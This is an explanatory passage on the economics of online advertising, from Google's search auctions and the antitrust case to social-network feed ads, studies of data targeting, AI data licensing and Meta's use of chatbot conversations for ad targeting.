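Google's rule brings in 23% more from the same bids. The average price of a click is lower ($1.33 instead of $1.44), but there are 60 clicks per thousand searches instead of 45. B pays more per click for second place than A pays for first, which gives B a good reason to write a better advertisement. If B raised its expected rate to 0.03, its price would fall from $2.00 to $1.33.

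Google's rule does not always earn more than ranking by bid alone. If A and C were the only bidders for one place, A would win under both rules. It would pay $1.00 if bid alone counted but $0.80 under Google's rule, which gives A a discount for its higher click-through rate. Advertisers would also change their bids if the rule changed, so the comparison illustrates how the rule works but is not a measure of what it was worth to Google.

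Yahoo still ranked advertisers by bid alone in mid-2006. By then, Google had replaced the click-through rate with a less transparent "quality score", which also included factors such as the relevance of the advertisement's text and the quality of the advertiser's website.

### What the auction needed

Search suited this kind of auction unusually well, mainly because advertisers can bid on what users say they are looking for in their queries. It is also reasonable to ask each advertiser for a single bid covering every position on the page, as long as a click is worth about the same in each. Edelman and colleagues cite evidence that the chance of a purchase differs only moderately between positions.

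Advertisers and search engines could both count clicks. Advertisers would rather pay per sale and search engines would rather be paid per display, and Edelman and colleagues call paying per click a middle ground. Google needed click counts to calculate each advertisement's click-through rate, and advertisers needed them to see what their bids were buying. Google reported clicks and displays by the hour, so according to Varian, an advertiser could experiment for a few days and get a good idea of how many clicks different bids would bring.

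Prices also depend on having enough advertisers, because what each one pays depends on the advertiser ranked next. If B drops out of the example, A's price falls from $1.20 to $0.80, although a click is worth as much to A as before. C moves into second place and pays only the minimum. If that minimum is five cents, revenue per search falls from 8 cents to 4.1 cents, so losing one of three bidders costs the search engine almost half its revenue.

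Search terms are so varied that a search engine needs a very large number of advertisers, many of them small, to get several bidders on each term. Early web advertising was sold through individually negotiated contracts, typically with a minimum of a few thousand dollars a month. Self-service made small advertisers worth having as customers.

### Reserve prices and a dominant seller

A reserve price is the lowest price a seller will accept. At the time of Varian's study, Google charged five cents per click for the last advertisement on a page with unfilled places. A higher reserve price can raise what advertisers pay, as another competitor would. Suppose B is no longer bidding and the search engine sets a reserve price of $0.90 per click. A and C both pay $0.90, and revenue rises from 4.1 cents per search to 6.3 cents. At $1.50, C drops out but A still pays, and revenue reaches 7.5 cents.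 Above $2, A drops out too and the search engine earns nothing.

So a search engine can raise its prices without anybody bidding more. How far it can raise them depends partly on how well it can guess what clicks are worth to advertisers, and partly on whether advertisers can reach the same customers elsewhere. A reserve price of $1.50 may drive advertiser A to another search engine if it can reach those customers there, but if nearly everyone uses the same search engine, A has to pay or do without them.

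A search engine can also raise prices, less visibly, through its quality scores. In the example with all three advertisers, suppose the search engine credits B with a click-through rate of 0.03, although the true rate is 0.02. B's bid times its rate rises from $0.06 to $0.09. A stays in first place and gets the same clicks, but its price rises from $1.20 to $1.80, and it would have no easy way to find out why.

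These possibilities mattered in the American government's antitrust case against Google over search, because they mean that a company can influence the prices of advertisements it sells by auction. When the Department of Justice questioned Varian, Google's chief economist, he agreed that a monopolist could influence the result of an auction by changing the algorithm, and that it would have a number of levers for doing so. He was speaking of monopolists in general, but in its slides for the court, the department argued that Google itself used "knobs" and "tunings" to raise prices.

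The court ruled against Google on August 5, 2024, finding that it had used monopoly power to charge more than a competitive price for general search text ads, the written ads on a general search engine's results pages, and earned monopoly profits by doing so. The Department of Justice's slides *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* also quote the court's findings that Google's price increases were profitable and took prices substantially above the competitive level.

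The court found that the product had become worse as well. Google's reports gave advertisers less information about which searches their advertisements appeared on, and advertisers could no longer opt out of keyword matching, in which Google enters them into auctions for searches similar to the terms they chose. Both changes could plausibly raise prices. Wider matching brings more bidders into each auction, and an advertiser that can't see which searches it is paying for has a harder time avoiding the bad ones.

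If the findings are right, a company with strong competitors would earn less from this kind of auction than Google did. Some of Google's revenue came from a good way of selling clicks, and some came from advertisers having few other places to buy them. The passages in the slides do not include how much came from each.

The government and Google have both appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, a practice the trial judge allowed, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to reverse the ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly requested a hearing as soon as December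 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

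## How social networks came to sell places in the feed, 1997 to 2013

Advertisers bid on search queries because somebody who types "golf clubs" may well want to buy some. Social networks gave them no queries to bid on, since people opened the sites to see a cousin's wedding photographs or find out who was going to a party. The early networks therefore had large audiences but little to sell to advertisers. The first opened in 1997, and the largest, Facebook, did not find a form of advertising that worked on phones as well as computers until 2012.

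The difference shows up in the price of a display. In the earlier golf club example, a thousand displays on a search engine earned $29.60. Suppose that on a social network only one user in 2,000 clicks on an advertisement, and that advertisers pay 50 cents per click because these visitors are less likely to buy. A thousand displays then bring in 25 cents. (The click-through rates and the 50 cents are invented.)

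Social networks could make up for some of this with the time people spent on them. In December 2011, users together spent an average of 9.7 billion minutes a day on Facebook on personal computers, according to its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed before the company sold shares to the public. Facebook's advertising revenue for that quarter was about $940 million, or roughly six cents per hour of use. The company was already making large profits because people used it for so many hours and each hour cost very little to supply.

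### The first networks and MySpace's guarantee

SixDegrees, which opened in 1997, let people list their friends and look through their friends' friends. Several million people joined. YouthStream Media Networks, which marketed to students, bought it for about $125 million around the end of 1999, didn't find a way to make it profitable, and closed it about a year later.

Friendster followed in 2002 and grew even faster. Its founder, Jonathan Abrams, reportedly turned down $30 million from Google in 2003 and took money from venture capitalists instead. The site then became very slow because its computers took too long to work out who was connected to whom. Many of its American users left for MySpace before Friendster had much revenue.

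MySpace did get a large income from advertising, thanks to Google. The media company News Corp had bought MySpace's parent for $580 million in 2005 and put the site in its Fox Interactive Media division. In August 2006 Google agreed to pay that division at least $900 million to supply search and text advertisements on its sites, provided they met traffic targets, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google & MySpace In $900 Million Deal On Search & Contextual Ads* (2006). The Register (2006) reported that Google replaced Yahoo, the owner of Overture, whose contract with MySpace had sixty days left.

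The guarantee covered three and a half years from the start of 2007, or about $257 million a year. A Merrill Lynch analyst had predicted that all of Fox Interactive Media would take in $296 million in 2006, according to Next TV. Google may have been paying partly to protect its search engine. Fox said that most people who left MySpace went to Google, so a rival's search box on every MySpace page could have taken many searches away from Google.

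Google hoped to do for social networks what it had done for search, but its text advertisements appeared on pages where people were not searching. In January 2008 it told investors that advertising on social networks was earning less than it had expected. The contract put most of that risk on Google, since News Corp only had to deliver the traffic. But the guarantee did not make MySpace's pages more valuable to advertisers, and by the time it expired in 2010, Facebook had long since overtaken MySpace. The companies renewed the deal without giving figures, and Fortune's *Google and MySpace finalize search and advertising deal* (2010) predicted that the new terms would be far less generous. News Corp sold MySpace the following year for about $35 million.

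### What Facebook tried first

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at Harvard in 2004. Its early revenue came from banner ads and Flyers, which were cheap notices that students and local businesses could show to users at a particular college. Flyers were never a big business, but two of their features lasted. Buyers could place them without a salesperson, and they chose their audience by who people were rather than what they were looking for.

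In August 2006, just after Google's deal with MySpace, Microsoft agreed to supply banners and sponsored links on Facebook. In October 2007 it extended the arrangement to other countries and paid $240 million for 1.6% of Facebook's shares. The investment was more than Facebook's 2007 revenue of $153 million, and more than its combined net losses for 2007 and 2008 of $194 million. So Microsoft mattered more to Facebook as an investor than as a seller of advertisements, at least at first. Facebook took over selling its own display advertising in 2010.

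In November 2007, Facebook launched Beacon, which turned users' purchases into recommendations, with 44 partner websites. When a user bought something from a partner, code on the partner's site reported the purchase to Facebook, which could then announce it to the user's friends. A friend's purchase is a more persuasive advertisement than a banner and costs nothing to write.

However, people had not agreed to advertise what they bought. One user, Sean Lane, bought a diamond ring as a surprise for his wife, who found out about it from Facebook. Beacon also sent Facebook information about people who were not logged in. Within a month of the launch, Facebook began asking for permission before publishing a purchase, but a group of users still sued. Facebook shut Beacon down in September 2009 and paid $9.5 million into a fund for privacy and security to settle the case. Zuckerberg later called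 Beacon a mistake.

Facebook also tried charging users. From February 2007 it sold virtual gifts for $1 each. These were small pictures of things like cakes and teddy bears that users could post on a friend's profile. It closed the gift shop in 2010. In 2012 it began letting people pay to make their own posts more prominent, but the revenue was too small to matter, according to Facebook's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2013).

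### A commission on games

Other companies did make a lot of money selling virtual goods. Facebook had opened its site to outside developers in 2007, and the most successful of them made games. In Zynga's FarmVille, for example, players could buy virtual tractors for their farms.

Facebook introduced a currency called Facebook Credits in 2009 to take a share of these sales. A player bought Credits from Facebook with a credit card and spent them in a game. Facebook then paid the developer the value of the Credits minus a fee of up to 30%, and counted only the fee as revenue. Zynga agreed to use the system in May 2010, and from July 2011 Facebook required nearly all games on its site to use it. Facebook dropped the currency in 2013 and let games charge in dollars or euros, but kept the fee.

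The table combines figures from the registration statement with those that Facebook reported in later years. Mobile means phones and tablets.

| Year | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Advertising's share of revenue | Payments and other fees | Mobile share of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $153m | −$124m | no breakdown | no breakdown | none |
| 2008 | $272m | −$55m | no breakdown | no breakdown | none |
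| 2009 | $777m | $262m | 98% | $13m | none |
| 2010 | $1,974m | $1,032m | 95% | $106m | none |
| 2011 | $3,711m | $1,756m | 85% | $557m | none |
| 2012 | $5,089m | $538m | 84% | $810m | 11% |
| 2013 | $7,872m | $2,804m | 89% | $886m | 45% |
| 2014 | $12,466m | $4,994m | 92% | $974m | 65% |
| 2015 | $17,928m | $6,225m | 95% | $849m | 77% |

(Operating profit fell in 2012 mainly because Facebook recorded $1.57 billion of pay in shares, most of it triggered by selling shares to the public that May.)

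For a while the commission looked like a substantial second source of revenue, growing from almost nothing in 2009 to about 15% of the total in 2011. The commission was 30% or less, so the $557 million collected in 2011 means that players spent at least $1.9 billion on virtual goods that year.

Almost all the fees came from games, though, and most came from Zynga's games. Those fees and the advertisements Zynga bought to attract players made up 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011. That figure excludes what other advertisers paid to appear beside Zynga's games. Zynga's share fell to 9% in 2012 and was 7% in the last quarter of that year.

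The growth then stopped as people moved from computers to phones. Facebook could charge a fee for purchases on its own website because it controlled the sale there, but players on phones generally paid through the app stores of Apple and Google, which charged their own commissions. In 2015 revenue from payments and other fees fell by 13%, and Facebook expected payments to keep declining as people used computers less.

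### Advertisements in the feed and on phones

Phones threatened Facebook's advertising too. In December 2011, more than 425 million of its 845 million monthly users visited it on a mobile device, where it showed them no advertisements. Facebook warned investors that its revenue could suffer if people used phones instead of computers, and that its ability to earn money on phones was "unproven". Investors took the warning seriously after the company went public. The shares fell from $38 to under $20, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Zuckerberg*, which also reports that Zuckerberg admitted Facebook had started 2012 with "no ads in our apps at all".

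On computers, Facebook put most of its advertisements in a column on the right of the page, where users could easily ignore them. A phone screen had no room for that column, so advertisements had to go in the news feed, the list of friends' posts that people mainly came to see. An advertisement there was as wide as a friend's photograph and hard to scroll past without glancing at it.

Facebook began with sponsored stories, a milder version of Beacon. If a user clicked the "Like" button for Red Bull, Red Bull could pay to show the like more prominently to the user's friends. Facebook put sponsored stories in the feed in early 2012, first on computers and then on phones, and added other kinds of feed ads during the year. Digital Commerce 360 reported that 65% of Facebook's advertisers were using the feed by the end of 2012, up from 50% three months earlier.

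Users sued Facebook over sponsored stories, as they had over Beacon. Facebook had put their names and pictures in advertisements without permission, and the settlement eventually paid them $15 each. Facebook dropped the format in 2014. By then it no longer needed friends' endorsements to fill the feed, because advertisers were buying places there for ordinary advertisements.

Facebook's mobile advertising revenue doubled from $152 million in the third quarter of 2012 to $306 million in the fourth. A year later it was about $1.24 billion, or 53% of the company's advertising revenue for the quarter. Over the same year, revenue from ads on computers grew only from about $1.02 billion to $1.10 billion.

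Facebook's advertising on computers brought in between $3.8 billion and $4.0 billion in every year from 2012 to 2015, while its mobile advertising rose from about $0.5 billion to $13 billion. Mobile advertising had earned nothing at the time of the warning, and within four years it was earning more than three times as much as advertising on computers.

Facebook did this while showing fewer advertisements. In 2014 the number shown fell by 40% and the average price rose by 173%. In 2015 the number fell by another 38% and the price rose by another 140%. Facebook therefore showed little more than a third as many advertisements in 2015 as in 2013, at more than six times the price, and earned about 2.4 times as much from them.

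Not all of the price increase came from the feed. In 2014 Facebook replaced many of the small advertisements outside the feed with fewer, more prominent ones, which would have raised the average price anyway. The total number of displays fell, even as the company put more advertisements in the feed. But the feed clearly contributed to the increase, because advertisements there cost far more than those in the right-hand column, a difference Facebook attributed partly to their prominent position. Annual revenue per monthly user rose from $5.32 in 2012 to $11.96 in 2015.

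### Customer lists and measured sales

A prominent place is worth little if the advertisement is irrelevant. A feed has no search query to match advertisements to, so Facebook matched them to what it knew about its users. Its rules required people to use their real names, and many also entered their age, town, college, employer, relationship status and interests. A concert promoter could advertise to people who lived near the concert hall and had "Liked" the band. Facebook described such people as having "inferred intent", meaning that they might want tickets even though they had not asked for any.

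In 2012 Facebook added a more direct method called Custom Audiences. A shop uploads its customers' email addresses or phone numbers after software has turned them into codes. Facebook encodes its own users' details the same way and looks for matches. The shop can then show advertisements to its existing customers, or exclude them and pay only to reach new ones. Another new product, Facebook Exchange, let advertisers bid in real time to reach people who had recently visited their websites. Someone who looked at boots in an online shop but didn't buy them could see the same boots advertised on Facebook. This gave Facebook some of the evidence of intent that a search engine gets from a query, although the evidence came from other companies' websites.

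Advertisers also needed to know whether feed advertisements led to sales. Few people click on an advertisement for shampoo, but some who see it may buy the shampoo in a supermarket a week later. Facebook began to match shops' sales records with the users who had seen an advertisement. On this measure, it said, feed advertisements brought in eight times what they cost, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Half of Facebook Q4 Ad Revenue Came from Mobile*. That figure may overstate the effect, because Facebook had every reason to publish its best results and some of the buyers would have bought anyway, especially if the shop had aimed the advertisement at its own customers. Only a comparison with similar people who did not see the advertisement can show how many sales it caused.

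Advertisements for apps were much easier to measure. When a user tapped on a game's advertisement in the feed and installed the game, the company could count the installation within minutes. In early 2014 Facebook told investors that revenue from these advertisements was growing strongly. Many of the buyers were game developers, the same kind of company that had been paying Facebook a commission. Although Facebook could not take 30% of what players spent on phones, it could charge developers for finding players.

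In early 2012, Facebook's advertisers could pay per thousand displays or per click. Two years later they could also bid per action, such as an installation. A game developer that knew what a new player was worth could bid that amount and let Facebook work out who was likely to install the game.

### Twitter and LinkedIn

Twitter, a network for short public messages, sold places in its feed before Facebook did. It was founded in 2006 and had almost no revenue for its first three years. In late 2009 it licensed its messages to Google and Microsoft for use in their search engines. In April 2010 it introduced promoted tweets, messages that advertisers paid to make more visible. These first appeared in Twitter's own search results, where they worked much like Google's advertisements. Twitter began to put them in users' feeds in 2011.

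Twitter ended up with much the same business model as Facebook but earned less from it. In 2013 it made a loss on revenue of $665 million, about 89% of which came from advertising. Its revenue was about $3 per monthly user, compared with just under $7 at Facebook. One likely reason is that Twitter knew less about its users, who did not have to give their real names or say much about themselves. This information made the feed valuable and was harder to copy than the format.

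LinkedIn, a network for professional contacts that opened in 2003, never came to depend on advertisers. It started selling job listings and subscriptions in 2005, when it was still small. In 2013 it had revenue of $1.53 billion, more than twice Twitter's. About 56% came from recruiting, 24% from advertising and 20% from subscriptions.

Most of the recruiting revenue came from employers and agencies that paid for access to the whole membership. Ordinary members could see only part of the network and could not write freely to strangers. A recruiter with a paid licence could search every profile for, say, engineers in Munich who speak Polish, and write to them directly. Recruitment agencies often charge a fifth or more of the new employee's annual salary, so a licence costing several thousand dollars a year could pay for itself with a single hire.

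Members of both LinkedIn and Facebook wrote their own profiles for free. A LinkedIn profile is essentially a CV, and some companies will pay a lot to search through CVs. Hardly anybody would pay to search through Facebook users' holiday photographs, so Facebook had to earn money from its profiles indirectly, by using them to choose advertisements. LinkedIn is therefore a useful exception only for services whose users are valuable to a particular group of buyers. It also shows that a social network could sell advertisements without making them its main business.

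### What was new and what came from search

Much of Facebook's advertising system resembled Google's. Small companies could open an account by themselves, set a budget and bid for clicks. In 2008 Facebook hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had run Google's online sales, as its second-in-command.

Facebook ranked advertisements much as Google did, but added an estimate of how relevant each one was to the user. It used a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which Google and Yahoo had passed over for search. Facebook said its auction encouraged advertisers to bid the most they were willing to pay.

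Facebook also set reserve prices. When it raised them in late 2011, it showed fewer advertisements at a higher average price, and it estimated that the two effects roughly cancelled out. A year later it lowered them, which mainly affected Asia and the developing world, and sold more advertisements at a lower average price. Unlike the price increases in the Google antitrust case, the 2011 increase brought in hardly any extra money. That may mean that Facebook's advertisers had more alternatives, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single change, which was meant to remove poor advertisements.

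The feed format was new compared with search. A search engine puts advertisements next to the results, and shows none if nobody wants to advertise on the search term. A feed has no natural end and no subject, so it can show an advertisement every few posts, whatever the user is reading about.

For decades, companies had chosen people by identity when they mailed catalogues to selected addresses. Facebook could do it for a billion people, on every device where they logged in, and change the selection at any moment. It is hard to measure how much information about identity adds to the price of an advertisement, but it let Facebook sell advertising that did not depend on a search query.

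Search companies had counted the sales that followed advertisements before Facebook did, usually by tracking a user from a click to an online checkout. Because Facebook knew who was logged in, it could connect an advertisement on a phone with a purchase on a computer or in a shop, even if the user hadn't clicked. This purchase data mattered more in a feed than in search, where a query such as "golf clubs" already shows which advertisers are relevant. In a feed, a golf shop competes for the same place with a bank, a game and a brand of shampoo, and Facebook has to predict which of them the user will respond to. Its records of who had bought what after seeing which advertisement were its best data for that prediction.

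## What user data earns, and for whom

Facebook's records of what people liked and bought made its advertisements more valuable, but advertisers paid for places in the feed, not the records. A company can earn money from user data in three ways, though people often call all of them "selling data". It can use the data to choose which advertisements each person sees, or it can sell or license the data. It can also use the data to improve the product, which brings in no money directly but may attract more users.

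Suppose someone watches several videos about running. Meta can show them an advertisement for running shoes, or it could in principle sell a shoe company a list of runners. It can also show them more running videos. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that the system ranks posts partly by what a person has recently followed, liked or engaged with.

The large platforms made money mainly by targeting the advertisements they sold. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, including $196.2 billion from advertising and $2.2 billion from headsets and other hardware. Its apps earned another $2.6 billion, or 1.3% of the total, mostly from sources other than data sales, such as fees for business messages on WhatsApp. Data sales therefore can't have been a significant source of revenue.

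Meta has a good reason to keep its data rather than sell it. A shoe company that bought a list of runners could write to them as often as it liked without paying Meta again, but if it buys advertisements, it has to pay every time it wants to reach them.

The value of data for improving the product is harder to measure because it never appears as a separate line in the accounts. AI Singapore's *What Can the History of Data Tell Us* describes a loop in which the best product attracts the most users, whose data makes it even better. The judge in the Google search case took this advantage seriously enough to order Google, in September 2025, to share some of its search index and user data with competitors.

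### What targeting adds

Privacy laws offer one way to measure the value of targeting, because they take some of the data away. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011) studied a European directive that limited advertisers' ability to track people across the web, which five countries put into effect in 2003 and 2004. They used 3.3 million survey responses from 9,596 banner campaigns over eight years. In each campaign a research firm showed the banner to a random half of the people surveyed, then asked both halves whether they were likely to buy the product.

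After the laws took effect, banners in those countries became about 65% less effective, compared with banners elsewhere, at raising the share of people who said they would buy. The drop is in the ads' effect, not in sales. If a banner had raised the share from 40% to 42% before the laws, it would raise it to 40.7% afterward.

Goldfarb and Tucker also checked whether Europeans had simply grown tired of banners by looking at people who visited foreign websites. Banners worked as well as before on Europeans who visited sites outside Europe, but less well on non-Europeans who visited European sites, so the laws seem to have caused the drop. Banners lost more of their effect on news sites than on travel or parenting sites, where advertisers can already infer something about readers from the subject.

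Stated intentions don't measure revenue, but other researchers have compared what advertisers pay for users they can track and users they can't. Most of this tracking relied on third-party cookies, small files that an advertising company stores in a person's browser to recognise the browser on different websites.

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) examined sales on an advertising exchange, where websites auction impressions, each a single showing of an ad. Americans could opt out of targeting based on their behaviour through the industry's AdChoices programme. Only 0.23% of impressions went to people who had done so, although many Americans tell surveys they care about privacy. Those impressions sold for 52% less than comparable ones, a loss of about $8.58 in advertising spending for each person who opted out.

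People who opt out tend to know more about technology than other users. The study adjusted for the different websites they visit, according to AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad*, but it could not assign people to opt out at random. In 2019 Google disabled third-party cookies for a random part of the traffic to its largest publishers, and their revenue from that traffic also fell by 52% on average. Google sells targeted advertising, so it had an interest in finding a large drop, but the random design makes the result hard to dismiss.

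Other estimates are much smaller. In 2019 Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti found that a cookie raised a large American media company's revenue per advertisement by only about 4%. *How GDPR Changed the Game for Display Advertising* (Fortin, 2025) describes another study, which followed a large American publisher that sold advertising by the click. The publisher's revenue changed little in the five weeks after Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a stricter privacy law, took effect in 2018. But the share of its users who consented to tracking hardly changed either, so the publisher had lost little data.

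The studies disagree partly because they count different parties' money. An advertiser that targets by cookie also pays companies that supply audience data. Without the cookie, it saves those fees, so the price it pays can fall by more than the website's income.

A more important problem is that most studies compare tracked and untracked users at the same time. If one golfer in a hundred opts out, a golf shop can spend its whole budget on the other 99, and the price of reaching the hundredth falls. If all of them opt out, the shop still needs customers and may bid more for ads on golf websites. The 52% therefore measures what it costs a website when a few of its visitors are hard to track, and it would be a mistake to apply it to all advertising revenue.

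In *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*, Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) tested whether advertisers adapted after Apple blocked third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers from September 2020. They randomly sampled 100,000 ad displays a month from early 2020 to autumn 2021 and compared iPhones with Android phones, which the block did not affect. Revenue per display fell temporarily on iPhones and rose temporarily on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people. On average, websites lost no revenue per display in the long run.

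Android phones are an imperfect comparison, because advertisers who could no longer track iPhone users may have paid more to reach Android users. That would exaggerate the initial fall on iPhones. The data also cover revenue per display, not total revenue. Kircher and colleagues think revenue probably recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. If so, advertisers had not learned to do without the data. YouTube stopped targeting advertisements on children's videos under a rule that left no such alternative, and creators then made considerably fewer of those videos.

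### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple went further in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused. Meta still knew what they did on Facebook and Instagram but lost much of its information about what they did elsewhere, including whether they bought something after seeing an ad.

On an investor call quoted by MacTrast, Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's second-in-command, described two effects. Meta targeted advertisements less accurately, so each sale cost the advertiser more, and advertisers found it harder to measure sales. The two effects reinforce each other because Meta uses records of past sales to target the next advertisement.

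In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, forecast that Apple's changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year, Fortune (2022) reported. This was almost 9% of Meta's 2021 advertising revenue of about $115 billion. Meta's shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

The $10 billion is Meta's own forecast, made while it was publicly campaigning against Apple's prompt, and nobody outside the company could check it. Meta's advertising revenue did fall by about 1% in 2022, but the strong dollar and competition from the video app TikTok also hurt it. Kircher and colleagues cite two independent estimates of the prompt's effect. One found that app developers earned 20% less per display, and the other that prices on Facebook fell by 10%. Neither estimate covers a long enough period to show whether the market recovered.

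Meta's advertising revenue recovered, and in 2025 it was about 70% higher than in 2021, even though the prompt was still in place. Meta had invested heavily in AI that used its remaining data to predict what people would respond to. The $10 billion is also a poor measure of what all of Meta's user data is worth, because it covers only part of the data, from one company's phones, and Meta never had to sell advertisements without knowing what its users liked.

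### Selling the data itself

Twitter was one of the few social networks to earn much from selling data. After its first licences to Google and Microsoft, it sold access to its stream of public messages to companies that tracked things like what people said about a brand or a share price. Data licensing brought in about $70 million in 2013, 11% of Twitter's revenue. The share was the same in 2021, at $572 million of $5.1 billion, but the $572 million also includes fees from an advertising exchange Twitter owned.

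Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, found a new kind of buyer for its users' posts in companies that train language models. Its forums contain two decades of people answering each other's questions, which is useful training material. Reddit disclosed in the registration statement for its 2024 share sale that it had signed data licences that January worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. It expected at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a licence in May.

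Reddit earned about $115 million in 2024 from sources other than advertising, mostly from these licences. That was 9% of its total revenue, or a little over a dollar per daily user, compared with nearly $13 from advertising. In 2025 this non-advertising revenue grew to about $140 million, while advertising revenue grew from $1.2 billion to about $2.1 billion. Google's search licences followed a similar path twenty years earlier.

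Still, a licence costs Reddit almost nothing to supply, because its users have already written the posts. Reddit can also license the same posts to several AI companies. Few other websites have enough suitable text to negotiate on these terms.

### Why AI companies mostly pay for data

Data licences are mainly an expense for the companies that train language models. These companies need large amounts of good text for training, and recent news to answer questions about current events. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to license articles from News Corp, MySpace's former owner. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. The Journal also reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

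Copyright claims can cost more than licences. In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors. Three months earlier, the judge had ruled that training a model on books was legal in itself, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The $3,000 is therefore not a market price for training on a book. Buying a copy of every book at $30 each would have cost Anthropic about $15 million.

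A licence for training data is a fixed cost, since the company pays the same whether a thousand or a billion people use the model. A licence for news can instead give publishers a share of revenue. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced in August 2025 that it would give publishers 80% of the revenue from a subscription called Comet Plus. This is closer to Google's AdSense, which shares advertising revenue with publishers, than to a fixed fee.

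It makes more sense for an AI company to keep its users' conversations than to sell them as Reddit sells posts, for the same reason that Meta keeps its list of runners. Reddit's users wrote for anyone to read, while people generally expect a conversation with a chatbot to be private. The buyers who would pay most for such conversations would also tend to be rivals training their own models.

### What a conversation reveals

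A search query is usually a few words long, and a like is a single click. Someone who searches for "hiking boots" may want to buy a pair, but the search engine has to infer which kind. In a conversation with a chatbot, the same person might explain that they are walking in Scotland in October, have wide feet, can spend $150 and returned their last pair because it leaked. If they reject the first suggestion, they will probably say why.

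A conversation with a chatbot could help with both problems advertisers had on social networks. It shows what the person wants, as a query does, and it contains the kind of personal detail that Facebook had to infer from profiles and likes. It may also show how close the person is to a decision, which neither a query nor a like shows very well.

People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Proton, which sells a competing assistant and has an interest in alarming people, warns that Meta could use such conversations to work out when somebody is lonely or impulsive and show them an advertisement at that moment. That is speculation, but these conversations are better material for this than a list of liked pages. But plenty of other conversations have little commercial value, because someone who wants help with a spreadsheet formula, for example, may not be about to buy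 anything.

### Meta's use of chats for advertising

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose which advertisements and posts to show them. Over a billion people a month were using Meta AI when the company announced the change (Meta, 2025). In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. The advertisements appear in the ordinary feeds, so Meta can profit from the conversations without putting advertisements in the chatbot.

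Besides what a user types, Facebook's privacy policy covers the AI assistant's answers, the actions a user asks it to take and any feedback, according to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. It also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. Meta had collected conversations before, as Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* points out, but it changed what it used them for.

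Meta promises not to use conversations about certain topics to show advertisements, including health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership. These topics can be hard to separate from shopping, since someone who wants boots that won't hurt a bad knee is also talking about health. Conversations on WhatsApp do not affect what people see on Facebook or Instagram unless they have linked their accounts.

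*Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that users can adjust the kinds of advertisements they see but cannot opt out of the use of their chats. Meta left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the change. European regulators had already fined it €200 million in April 2025 for giving users too little choice about personalised advertising. Meta later agreed to offer people in the EU a version with advertisements that are less personalised, starting in January 2026.

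In the United States, 36 civil society groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to suspend the programme. It was still running at the end of July 2026, according to Proton.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the chats are worth to Meta, because it reports advertising revenue as a single figure. Its average price per advertisement rose by 12% in the first quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the change, compared with 6% in the quarter before. But Meta had expected exchange rates to add about four percentage points to revenue growth that quarter, up from one, and it was also improving its advertising systems in other ways.

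### Using chats to train models

OpenAI also uses what people say in ChatGPT to help choose the advertisements it shows there, but AI companies have been using conversations to improve their models for longer. A conversation can show where a model failed, such as when a user corrects it or repeats a question. A programmer who accepts some of a model's suggestions and deletes the rest is in effect rating them.

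Whether an AI company trains on users' data by default often depends on who is paying. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless the user turns this off, but does not train on business customers' data unless they agree. Companies would be unlikely to send their contracts and source code to a model that might be trained on them. Anthropic used to leave consumers' chats out of training by default. In the autumn of 2025 it asked consumers to choose whether to allow training, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days.

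LinkedIn trains its models on members' profiles and public posts. Naidu reports that in 2025 the company extended this to the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and some other places, where members can opt out.

European law treats training and advertising differently. Since May 2025 Meta has trained its models on public posts by adults in the EU and on their questions to Meta AI, unless they object. A German court refused to stop it from using the posts. Meta can therefore train its next model on a question about hiking boots from someone in Munich, but it has not extended its use of chats for advertising to the EU.

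## Subscriptions, from social networks to chatbots

People in the EU who don't want Meta to use their data for advertising can pay a monthly fee to see no advertisements. Search engines and social networks have seldom made much money from subscriptions. OpenAI, by contrast, started selling ChatGPT subscriptions about two months after launching the chatbot, and they became the company's main source of revenue.

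### Why search engines and social networks seldom charged

It is hard to charge for something that a competitor gives away. Serving one more search costs almost nothing, so a search engine funded by advertising can afford to serve anyone who doesn't want to pay a rival $5 a month. The paid search engine's advantage has to be worth more to users than the fee, and most people are satisfied with the free one.

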